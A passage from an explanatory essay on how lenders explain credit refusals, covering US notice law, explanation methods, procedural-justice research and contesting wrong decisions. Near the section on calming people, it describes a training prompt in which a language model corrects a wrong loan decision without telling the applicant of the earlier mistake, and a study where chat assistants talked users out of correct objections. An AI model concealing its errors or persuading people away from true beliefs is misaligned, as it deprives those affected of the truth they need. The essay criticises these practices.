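If the bank used a credit score from an outside company, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles Maya to that score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Because these factors explain the score rather than the bank's decision, they can't replace the bank's own reasons. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the bank must also name the company that supplied it, so Maya knows where to correct a mistake. However, PYMNTS notes that an applicant's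 rights over a rental record depend on how the lender obtained it.

It is unclear how lenders choose reasons in practice. Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms necessarily use the two methods in the comments. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes another way to calculate the reasons and observes that the rules prescribe little beyond requiring explanations to be clear and well supported.

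### What the consumer bureau said about complex models

The CFPB's 2022 guidance required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, however complex their models. If a model is so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone, using the model may itself break the law, according to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). The bureau's sample form lists common reasons such as "length of employment", and its 2023 guidance barred lenders from ticking the nearest one if it wasn't the real reason.

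The bureau withdrew both documents in 2025 and had not reinstated them by December 2026. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought wrote that the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. He also wrote that much of the old guidance went beyond the law, but neither of the two examples in the notice concerns refusal letters.

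The bureau also amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but the changes concern unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, according to Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* (2026).

So a lender with an opaque model has gained little legally, because it must still give the actual reasons and the comments make no exception for complex models. The bureau is probably less likely to act against it, having said it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. States and other federal agencies can still enforce much of consumer credit law.

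### What people do with the notices

Lenders have sent these notices for about 50 years, but there is little evidence about what people do after reading one. In 2019, Barocas and colleagues were still calling for research on which actions people take and which disclosures help them most. They mention work by Malte Ziewitz and Ranjit Singh on how people try to repair their credit.

Experiments on the wording of refusals often use invented customers. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), for example, Julie applies for an $18,000 loan and learns that an algorithm refused her because of her 52% debt-to-income ratio. Some explanations give only the figure that would change the decision, while others add what the customer could do to reach it. Such a study can show which wording people prefer, but not whether a real applicant would pay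 off her car loan, or be approved next time if she did.

The reader tests by Arunkumar V are even further from real applicants, because the readers are language models. The paper identifies a plausible harm from giving selective reasons in benefit decisions: an applicant who is told only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, apply again, and lose more time and money when the agency refuses her again. How often this happens with loans is unknown, so the claim that notices educate consumers rests mostly on what Congress hoped in 1976.

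### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues group these notices with counterfactual explanations because both give a few facts and leave out the rest. They argue that such explanations are useful only if four assumptions hold: that changing a fact corresponds to a clear action, that the data alone can put different facts on a common scale, that the facts matter only for this decision, and that the model is stable, consistent in direction and limited to yes-or-no decisions.

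Several of these assumptions fail in Maya's case. Moving lowered her debts but lost her the points for her address, the bank's scale treated four years of waiting as a small change, and a refitted model could stop rewarding long stays.

The facts a lender considers also affect other parts of an applicant's life. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who wants a new job for its better health insurance and is unlikely to stay in the old one just because a lender recommends longer employment. A fact that the lender left out of its explanation can also count against an applicant, as it did when Maya moved.

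A stated reason can be hard to act on when a model's scores don't consistently rise or fall with the factor it names. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. An applicant who is given "length of employment" as a reason then can't tell whether hers was too short or too long, and someone who goes past the favoured range may score lower than before.

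Interest rates give the bank a more tempting choice. Suppose it lends at 12% to people who score at least 400 and at 7% to people who score at least 440. It can truthfully tell Maya that a debt ratio of 20% would get her a loan. It need not add that the same debt ratio with an income of €40,000 would get her the cheaper one:

300 + (4 × 40) − (2 × 20) + (10 × 2) = 300 + 160 − 40 + 20 = 440

Maya may not even realise that the advice was about the expensive loan.

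To know which reason would help Maya most, even a bank with good intentions would have to find out whether she can get a raise, is ill or has a parent to look after. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the bank would have to intrude on her life to respect her ability to run it. The bank would still have to decide whether to tell her what counted most against her or what she could most easily change, which can be different things. Barocas and colleagues worry that a lender who always names the easy change could hide that a decision depended mainly on something nobody can change.

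### When methods disagree and interests conflict

Complex models give the bank even more explanations to choose from. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often identified different facts as most important to the same prediction, and the data scientists the researchers questioned had no established way to choose between them. Testing which explanation is most faithful to the model may not resolve this, because the tests can also conflict, a problem addressed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

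This is a nuisance for an engineer who wants to improve a model, but the engineer has no reason to prefer a misleading answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, considers cases where the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. The bank wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest, while Maya wants grounds to contest the decision.

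They argue that the model represents the world through a small set of facts, so an explanation can use only those. Even within that set, they argue, no single explanation is the true one, because different explanation methods and settings give different answers and nothing in the model determines which is right. The bank can therefore pick an explanation that is hard to contest, without falsifying anything or designing the model to deceive a particular method.

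The argument is strong for complex models but needs some qualification for scorecards. Maya's scorecard determines how many points each fact earns her, so only the comparison is open. Neither comparison in Regulation B would make income her main reason, but a bank that could choose any comparison group might be able to do so by comparing her with high earners who move often. A law that limits the comparisons therefore reduces the bank's freedom to choose the reasons, and a law that prescribed one comparison would reduce it further.

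The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2025) that explanations designed to give people feasible advice are open to manipulation and should aim at understanding instead. The name suggests a comparison with researchers who analyse their data in many ways and publish only the result they like. If Maya's bank expected complaints about its address rule, it could similarly calculate each applicant's reasons by both permitted methods and send whichever list put the address lower.

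Maya could not discover this from her own letter, because no single letter would contain a false statement. Someone would have to compare many letters with the files behind them. Regulators have given up one source for such comparisons in small-business lending. The bureau's 2026 rule no longer requires lenders to report their reasons for refusing credit, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

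### Remedies tested on Maya

Barocas and colleagues want lenders to at least disclose how they generate their explanations. If Maya's letter stated that the bank had compared her with all applicants, she could work out that "length of residence" explains why she scored below average and that reaching the average might not be enough. This disclosure would cost the bank almost nothing. It would work better if the bank also had to use the same method for everyone, since it could otherwise keep switching methods and disclose each one truthfully.

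If the bank gave Maya several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, she could choose the change that suits her. This seems the most useful remedy for her, but banks may resist it because it reveals how their scorecards work. Her three ways of reaching 400 show that €10,000 of income, 20 percentage points of debt and four years at an address are worth the same number of points. If Maya also knows that she was 40 points short, she can calculate every weight on the scorecard (40 ÷ 10 = 4, 40 ÷ 20 = 2 and 40 ÷ 4 = 10). Barocas and colleagues expect firms that want to protect their models to limit such disclosure.

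Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or at least mention that there is more than one. This works for rules that can each disqualify an applicant, like the asset and home rules for public housing. On a scorecard, every fact affects the total, so the bank would have to list all three for Maya and perhaps hundreds for someone scored by a larger model. Under Colorado's new duty to show customers all the data behind an AI refusal, the bank can't choose which data to show. Seeing the data would help Maya spot a wrong debt ratio, but it wouldn't show her how much each entry mattered.

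*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes selecting reasons by how likely a person is to be accepted after changing each fact. Suppose within a year Maya could earn at most €34,000, add one year at her address and cut her debt ratio to any whole percentage from 39 down to 15. Neither the extra income nor the extra year would bring her score to 400, but six of the 25 possible debt ratios, those from 20 down to 15, would. Debt therefore scores 24% and the other two facts score zero. The letter would name her debts, which is good advice if she can clear them without moving. It would leave out the address rule, although that rule takes more points off her score than any other when the bank compares her with the average applicant.

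Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who think the aim of explanations should be understanding, would consider that omission a serious fault. Maya's bank could satisfy them by sending her the scorecard and the cut-off, but a bank that uses a complex model has nothing so simple to send.

Barocas and colleagues also raise the idea of a fiduciary duty, which would oblige lenders to explain refusals in the applicant's best interests, much as a lawyer must act for a client. The bank could not then steer Maya towards the 12% loan while keeping quiet about the 7% one. But it would still know little about her life, and it would be hard to prove in court that the bank had chosen between two true reasons out of self-interest.

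Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the suggested change gets the loan even if the model has changed in the meantime. This would protect Maya if she spent four years reaching the target. It might also lead the bank to set more cautious targets or to give vaguer reasons, such as "length of residence", that don't commit it to anything.

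Finally, lenders could study which changes have worked for earlier applicants. Maya's bank could look up people who once scored around 360 and later got a loan, and tell her what most of them did. This advice would reflect what people had managed to do in practice, which none of the calculations from the model can provide. However, those people may have had more savings or steadier jobs than Maya, so what worked for them may be out of her reach.

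## Explanation as conversation, and its effect on the sense of fair treatment

Under nearly all of these remedies, Maya still only reads what the bank writes. People usually take turns when they explain things to each other, and Denis Hilton thought this was essential to explaining. On his account, which Miller recommends to designers, an explainer must find out why something happened and then tell a particular person. The explanation succeeds by filling a gap in what that person knows.

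Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adapt their explanations to the listener. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a researcher they believed was another participant. Some believed the listener already knew about George, some that the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight, and some that the listener knew about neither. Participants tended to pick one unusual cause they thought the listener hadn't heard about, so their explanations of the same assault varied with what they believed the listener knew.

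### What makes an answer helpful

Hilton argued that explanations should follow the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice set out for cooperative conversation. Grice sorted them into four groups, and Maya's bank could break any of them:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for. The bank breaks this if it tells Maya that moving house makes people worse at repaying, which its records can't show.
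- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs and no more. The bank breaks this if it names one obstacle when there are two, or if it sends her a list of 130 facts.
- Relation: be relevant. The bank breaks this if Maya asks why it accepted her lower-paid neighbour and it cites her income.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. The bank breaks this if it writes only "length of residence".

Quantity is probably the hardest to get right. Arunkumar V looked at 17,859 explanations in which language models had given at least one complete and true reason for a refusal with several causes. In 37% of them, the applicant could not have changed the decision by acting on the facts mentioned. Asking the models to list every rule that caused the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve.

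Saying too much can also mislead listeners. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. When they added irrelevant details about him, people predicted better grades for the student who studied 3 hours and worse grades for the one who studied 31. Listeners apparently assume that a speaker mentions only what is relevant, so they take the details into account. In a later experiment, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the details had been selected at random, and the effect disappeared.

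Language models can now write refusal letters that are much more detailed than a ticked box. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a credit model's output. The letter gives the requested loan length, 48 months, as the strongest reason for the refusal and says the average among approved applicants is about 18. It also says the applicant's credit history counted in their favour, which is kind but doesn't explain the refusal, and might make the 48 months seem less decisive. Anyone who received this letter would probably want to know whether 36 months would be short enough, but the letter doesn't say and the applicant has no way to ask.

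Asking again matters even more when the applicant doubts a fact. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar found that most statements in everyday explanations defend a claim the speaker has already made rather than name a cause. Maya might agree that a debt ratio of 40% would get her application rejected and still ask how the bank arrived at 40%. In a conversation, the bank would have to produce its figures, which could reveal a mistake.

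### Systems that answer questions

Chat systems are supposed to give people this ability to ask again. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. A language model reads the question and picks one of 11 functions, such as explaining a prediction or testing a change to the facts. The function runs on the scoring model, and the language model puts the result into words. If Maya asked what would happen with a debt ratio of 20%, the system would rescore her file with that number and tell her the result.

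Thirty lay people used this system and an older one, which relied on a fixed grammar, to answer questions about a model that predicts diabetes. They got 92.1% of the answers right with the new system and 59.0% with the old one, and the new system took about half as many turns per correct answer. Since both systems had the same explanations to draw on, the improvement came from handling questions better. But both were chat systems, so the result doesn't show that either is better than a letter. In a separate test, between 6% and 9% of the new system's replies were not fully faithful to what the function had returned.

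Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, avoid this last problem by never passing the results to the language model. The model chooses which function to run, and a fixed template displays the output. The researchers compared their system with a dashboard, a screen of charts that users click through, and found advantages in both. The study had only five participants, so it can suggest design ideas but can't measure much.

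Studies comparing chat with written material have had mixed results. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people explanations of how AI models classified images. One group discussed the explanations with a system trained for this purpose, another discussed them with an ordinary model, and a third read about them on their own. The group with the trained system improved most in comprehension, by a large margin. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people charts explaining a flawed model of bicycle rentals, along with either a chat assistant or a fixed page of questions and answers. The two groups did not differ noticeably. Overall, participants correctly answered about 48% of the questions about the model, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and 33% of those about where it went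 wrong, compared with 17% from guessing.

One possible reason is that Kruschel and colleagues wrote their fixed page partly from questions people had asked in a trial run. A bank that knows what refused applicants usually ask could answer those questions in a letter. Participants also made only modest use of the help they had, and 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The most worrying results come from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 306 people judged ten loan applications, saw an AI system's advice and then made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, those who saw only the advice kept their correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those who also had a dashboard of explanations and 11% for those who could discuss the advice with a language model.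 The language model group was also the worst at identifying which facts had most influenced the AI's advice. Their final decisions were about as accurate as those of people who had no explanations, because they also accepted more good advice.

These participants were in the position of a loan officer rather than an applicant. But if the effect carries over, a fluent assistant could talk Maya out of a correct belief that the bank had made a mistake. She might also trust the assistant more than a letter. Miller describes an experiment by David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw in which people heard about a car accident from either a neutral bystander or the driver. They later recalled the account's false assumptions as facts if the bystander had given it, but not if the driver had. Applicants may similarly see a bank's letter as self-interested and a polite assistant as neutral, although both come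 from the bank.

Chat can also leave an existing misunderstanding in place. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of whether an applicant would get a higher credit card limit. When participants looked for information that an explanation lacked, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, one kind of chart showed how the score would change if one fact changed, and some participants read it as showing how important that fact was. More explanations, whether from a dashboard or an ordinary chat system, did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers then built a system that points out when and why an explanation can't support a conclusion, and offers a different explanation that can answer the question. In an online study with 316 people, the system significantly improved participants' ability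 to recognise unsupported conclusions.

On this evidence, a bank that wants Maya to understand her refusal should focus less on letting her chat with the system than on having it state what it can't tell her. None of these tests involved people asking about a real decision that affected them, so they don't show how someone who urgently needs a loan would use such a system.

### Why people accept bad outcomes

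One reason to give people explanations is that they may feel fairly treated even if they understand little more than before. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) separates three aspects of this feeling. Distributive justice is about who gets what, procedural justice is about how the decision-maker reached the decision, and interactional justice is about whether people receive respect and an adequate explanation. Researchers often use "procedural justice" loosely for the last two together.

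Their best-known finding is that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers have replicated this in legal, medical and economic settings. Being heard contributes to the effect. Robert Folger found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. In 1990, Allan Lind and colleagues found that having a say could make a decision seem fairer even when people were heard too late to change anything.

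John Thibaut and Laurens Walker held that people value a fair procedure because it gives them some control over the result. Lind and Tom Tyler held that people also value it because it shows how the authority regards them, since an authority that listens and gives reasons treats them as people who matter. Lind's experiment is hard to explain by control alone.

Explanations seem to have similar effects. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined the results of 54 independent samples. They found that explanations strongly affected how fair people judged a decision to be and whether they cooperated, withdrew or retaliated afterwards. The link between adequate explanations and less retaliation was moderate to strong. Excuses, in which the decision-maker denies having had a real choice, worked better than justifications, in which it takes responsibility and defends what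 it did. This is a problem for anyone who wants explanations to make banks accountable, because "Our system doesn't allow it" may soothe Maya more than an honest defence of the address rule, even though it gives her no reasons to dispute.

### The photocopier experiment

A famous experiment suggests that a reason may not even need any content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The number of people who agreed was as follows:

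| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small. When the favour was large, the empty reason made no difference, and the real reason seemed to help, but the effect was not statistically significant. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a familiar request when little is at stake and pay attention to its content when more is.

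Later researchers have questioned this interpretation more than the numbers. *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action* (Benassi and colleagues, 1993) replicated the pattern but argued that agreeing to a request is a poor measure of whether someone is thinking. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reported four studies based on the same design, in which agreement depended on which reason people heard, suggesting that they were listening.

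The experiment gives little support for the idea that any explanation will do in lending, though people sometimes read it that way. Losing a loan is much more serious than waiting for a copier, and the empty reason failed as soon as the favour became large. Maya also isn't deciding whether to agree to a request, since the bank has already refused her. The danger for her is a reason that sounds real but tells her little, such as "length of residence", and the experiment didn't test such reasons.

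### Judging automated decisions

Researchers have since asked whether people apply the same standards of justice to computers. Reuben Binns and colleagues ran three experiments in 2018 on decisions such as loan approvals and insurance quotes, and found that people largely do. Explanation style affected how just a decision seemed mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the situations obscured its effect. Experiments in which participants compare explanations side by side may therefore overstate the effect of style on refused applicants, who normally get only one explanation. Some participants also objected to the scoring itself as undignified, and the paper's title, *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, quotes one of them.

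In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues separated the effects of explanations, appeals and human oversight in a study of 267 people. Participants imagined that an algorithm had decided on their loan application. Explanations improved how fairly they felt they had been informed, while the possibility of contesting the decision improved how fair they found the procedure, so an explanation did not replace an appeal even in people's impressions. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either measure.

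The largest recent experiment is *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026). They had 1,919 job seekers in the United States choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and what else they offered. Each feature changed how often people chose a system by the following amounts:

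| Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | +27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | +6.8 |

People clearly wanted explanations, but they wanted a human decision about twice as much. This seems to conflict with Yurrita's finding on oversight. Wang and colleagues suggest the human's role may explain the difference, since a person made the decision in their systems but only supervised in Yurrita's.

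The value job seekers placed on an appeal hardly changed whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the statistical test ruled out a change of more than 3 points in either direction. The value of an explanation was also roughly constant. If job seekers wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, an appeal should have been worth much more at the 30% rate, where there are three times as many mistakes to correct. The result fits the theory that people value fair procedures partly for what the procedures express about their standing. It doesn't prove the theory, because people may also lose faith in a company's appeals when its system makes many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for them.

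Participants in this experiment saw only the words "meaningful explanation" and never read an actual explanation, so the experiment measured how much people want explanations, not how explanations affect them. An actual explanation can disappoint, and accurate information can make a process seem less fair. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), telling people that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups slightly lowered their ratings of how fair hiring procedures are, but did not change their other judgements of fairness.

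There is much less evidence on whether explanations make people more willing to appeal. Wang and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. But people may prefer a certain kind of review and still not ask for one. An explanation could make Maya more or less likely to appeal. If it reveals a mistake in her file, she has an obvious reason to appeal, but if it sounds sensible, she may not bother. She could also understand the decision better and find it fairer, yet become less likely to appeal. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the bank was right to refuse her.

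### Calming people without repairing anything

Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *A Procedural Sedative* (2025) that there is a serious risk of companies using explanations to placate people with information that doesn't help them contest a decision. Companies choose and write their own explanations, and have an interest in not being held responsible. Metikoš accepts that people can value being informed and heard whether or not it affects the outcome, but calls this a "double-edged sword" because it also leaves them open to manipulation. Agreeable explanations may do more harm than good if people have no real way to resist the decision.

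For example, the invented bank that wrongly refused 100 applicants received 40 complaints and corrected 20 of the refusals. Suppose it rewrites its letters in a warmer tone, so that people find them fairer and only 20 complain. If it still corrects half of the cases people complain about, it will correct only 10. Its customer survey results would improve, but uncorrected errors would rise from 80 to 90.

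Language models can now easily write warm explanations. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to write to loan applicants in a "polite, encouraging tone". The model receives this prompt after making a wrong decision, and must find the mistake and decide again without giving the applicant any hint that it is correcting an earlier decision. The prompt is part of a method for training models, not a bank's procedure for handling real complaints, and its request for clear and actionable language is reasonable. But a bank that gave its own system similar instructions would be hiding the earlier mistake from the wronged applicant, who needs to know about it.

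The experiment by He and colleagues is probably the best evidence for the worry. Participants gave up correct objections far more often when they could discuss the AI's advice. That is a problem, although an increase in trust alone would not be. In a meta-analysis, Shaw and colleagues found that explanations reduce retaliation and that excuses work best. Metikoš's argument depends on scored people dropping valid complaints after reading an explanation, which neither study tested. A bank could test this by randomly assigning different letters to refused applicants, checking all their files for errors, and comparing how many applicants with errors complained after each letter.

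Explanations don't always pacify people. With England's exam grades, a complete explanation would only have made the pupil ranked third angrier. Explanations are more likely to pacify when the decision-maker can choose a soothing reason, the person affected can't check it, and complaining takes effort.

A defender of explanations can reply that they can be worth giving even if they repair nothing. On this view, a bank that refuses Maya owes her its reasons because she is a person with plans of her own, and by staying silent it would treat her as a mere entry in a file. The bank would owe her those reasons even if the refusal was correct and she could do nothing about it. The findings by Folger and by Wang and colleagues show that many people care about being treated this way. Whether anyone owes them this treatment is a moral question that the findings can't settle.

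Lind found that people felt more fairly treated after a hearing that could no longer change the decision. Metikoš could cite this as evidence that an empty procedure easily satisfies people, and the defender as evidence that people value being heard for its own sake. A survey of how fair people felt can't show which reading is right, because both predict the same answers.

The difference depends more on what the bank does than on how Maya feels. If the reply is right, the bank owes her the reasons it actually acted on, and she should be able to respond to them. The bank does not meet this standard if it picks whichever permitted comparison is least likely to make her complain, even if its letter sounds respectful. One test is whether Maya would still feel fairly treated if she knew how the bank had chosen its reasons. If she would not, the bank has calmed her without giving her what the defender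 says she is owed.

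## Using an explanation to overturn a wrong decision

Being able to respond to the bank's reasons matters most when the bank has made a mistake. If Maya's debt ratio is really 15%, which would give her 410 points, advice on reducing her debts won't help her, and she needs the bank to reverse its decision.

People contest a refusal because they suspect it was wrong, whereas recourse means accepting the refusal as correct and working towards a better decision next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people information on which they can base a demand to revoke a decision. It also describes the two sides as adversaries. A bank has some reason to give Maya good advice about recourse, because it gains if she pays off her debts and becomes a safer borrower. It gains much less from helping her prove that it made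 a mistake, since she might then stop trusting it or bring a claim against it.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to reverse the decision. One loan statement might convince the bank that something is wrong with the 40%, but to get the loan, Maya would probably have to document all her debts. Huang and Grote adopt the lower standard, which only requires evidence of a serious possibility of error.

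### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask mainly about the higher standard, and begin by defining a correct decision. Suppose Maya's bank wants to lend only to people with more than a 90% chance of repaying. The decision that her true facts warrant and the decision the bank actually makes are then:

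warranted: lend if p(x) > τ

actual: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x stands for Maya's true facts, p(x) for the chance that someone with those facts repays, and τ for the bank's threshold of 90%. The bank doesn't know x or p for certain, so it uses the facts in its file, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂. Its actual decision can therefore be wrong because of errors in the file, the model, or both.

The paper calls a decision "epistemically correct" if it matches what the true facts warrant, and "normatively correct" if it matches what later turns out to be true, for example that Maya repays. If the file is accurate and 85% of people like Maya repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, even if she would have repaid and the refusal is therefore normatively incorrect.

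Freiesleben and colleagues base both standards on the bank's own aims because few disputes reach a court and a bank can't easily reject its own principles in a negotiation. But this means Maya can't use their framework to argue that a 90% threshold is too strict, or that her address shouldn't count at all.

### Why an explanation shows only that an error is nearby

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people could find mistakes by comparing an explanation with their own sense of how things work. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. LIME's local approximation of the tree also gave the loan amount a positive weight, as if asking for more money made someone a safer borrower. The applicant might well conclude that the refusal was wrong.

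That doesn't follow, because the tree may have been right to refuse the smaller loan and wrong to accept the larger one. (It was a poor model in any case. It was right about 68% of the test cases, and accepting everyone would have been right about 70%.)

The paper proves that this problem is general. Even if the applicant's common sense is correct, a conflict with an explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. The following example adapts the paper's own. A single fact, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals a person's true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to accept everyone above 50%. Its model doubles the true chance in the lower half of the scale, then wrongly starts to fall:

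| Value of the fact | True chance | Model's estimate | Warranted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Accept |
| 0.49 | 49% | 98% | Refuse | Accept |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Accept | Accept |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Accept | Accept |
| 0.74 | 74% | 52% | Accept | Accept |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Accept | Refuse |

Counterfactual explanations would tell the applicants at 0.20 and 0.80 that a change of 0.06 would have got them accepted. Both could reasonably object that such similar people should get the same decision, and both would be right that the model had misjudged someone. But the model wrongly rejected the applicant at 0.80, whereas it was right to reject the applicant at 0.20 and wrong to accept the neighbour at 0.26.

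The applicant at 0.80 has another clue, since it is odd that a lower value would have helped. LIME would show the same oddity at 0.60, where the model's estimate also falls as the fact rises. The estimates around 0.60 are wrong, but every decision within 0.1 of that value is right.

Anchors, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, looks for conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision in similar cases. For the applicant at 0.55, it could report that the model accepts everyone between 0.26 and 0.74. Someone who believes that a value below 0.5 justifies refusal would see a conflict. The model is wrong at 0.49, but not at 0.55.

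Common sense can also be wrong, so a conflict with it is even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. A lender, for example, has a good legal reason to accept an applicant aged 18 and refuse an otherwise identical one aged 17.

Freiesleben and colleagues add that most models make errors somewhere, so finding one near Maya is little evidence about whether her own decision was wrong. This is a convincing reason not to reverse a decision on an explanation alone, but a less convincing reason to refuse a review, since a strange explanation takes little effort to look into and some of the people who report one will be at 0.80.

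### Evidence that can be enough

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the bank's own standards. The simplest is evidence that the bank used wrong data. If Maya proves that her debt ratio is 15%, and the model accepts her with the corrected figure, the bank can defend the refusal only by casting doubt on its own model. An error that doesn't change the decision isn't enough. If her true ratio were 25%, she would score 390 and the bank would still refuse her. The paper therefore recommends showing people the data the model used and letting them run the model on a limited number of other values.

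Predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the same person, is harder to use. Suppose Maya's file is accurate after all, and the bank trains ten models on the same records by the same procedure. They differ only in choices that the bank has no strong reason to make one way or the other, such as the random numbers that start the training. Four accept Maya and six refuse her. If the warranted decision is to accept her, six of the models are wrong, and if it is to refuse her, four are. The paper's theorem puts this as a lower bound:

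chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that accept, share that refuse)

For Maya, this gives at least a 0.4 chance that a model picked at random makes the wrong decision. That chance applies before anyone knows which model the bank has picked, but we know that Maya's bank picked one that refused her. If refusing her is the warranted decision, the four models that accept her are in error and her bank's model is right. The 0.4 therefore shows that the bank's method is unreliable for people like Maya, which is a strong reason for a review. It doesn't show that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, and Freiesleben and colleagues seem to overstate its significance when they count it among the grounds for reversal.

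Ten models are also a small sample. Four acceptances out of ten are compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%, so the real bound could be as low as 0.12. The bank would need to train many more models. Under the paper's proposal, it would also draw them at random and without looking at Maya's facts, since it could otherwise pick ten that happen to agree.

The reason the models disagree also matters. If their estimates for Maya all lie between 88% and 91%, she is a borderline case under all of them, and accepting people whenever at least one model accepts them would just lower the threshold. If the estimates range from 60% to 99%, the bank doesn't know much about her and has better reason to review her application by hand.

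Freiesleben and colleagues call the last kind overruling evidence, meaning facts that the model did not use. Say Maya has signed a contract for a permanent job that starts next month. The scorecard has no field for it. The bank's refusal may be correct on the three facts it collected and still be wrong once someone takes the contract into account. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and early drafts, which a professor would consider even though the detection software did not use them.

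They support the idea with a theorem that deciding on more evidence never leads to more wrong decisions on average, provided the decision-maker uses the evidence perfectly. As stated, the theorem holds in general only for a decision threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank accepts applicants who seem to have at least a 90% chance of repaying. It accepts 200 applicants who each seem to have a 92% chance, and 16 default. If new evidence had split them into 100 people with a 99% chance and 100 with an 85% chance, the bank would have refused the second group. It would then have turned away 85 people who would have repaid and accepted one who defaulted, making 86 wrong decisions instead of 16. The bank would still have been better off, because a 90% threshold makes sense only if a default costs about nine times what a repaid loan earns. Weighting each mistake by its cost to the bank therefore repairs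 the theorem, but extra evidence may not help borrowers as a group.

The bank probably has no records of how signed contracts affect repayment. Maya would have to argue that hers matters enough to change the decision, and a person at the bank would have to decide whether to believe her. Applicants also submit only the evidence that favours them. A sensible reviewer would allow for that but still consider a contract that the bank can verify with one phone call.

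### Discrimination, poor fit and clerical error

Huang and Grote start from the mistakes instead, and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would help someone find each one.

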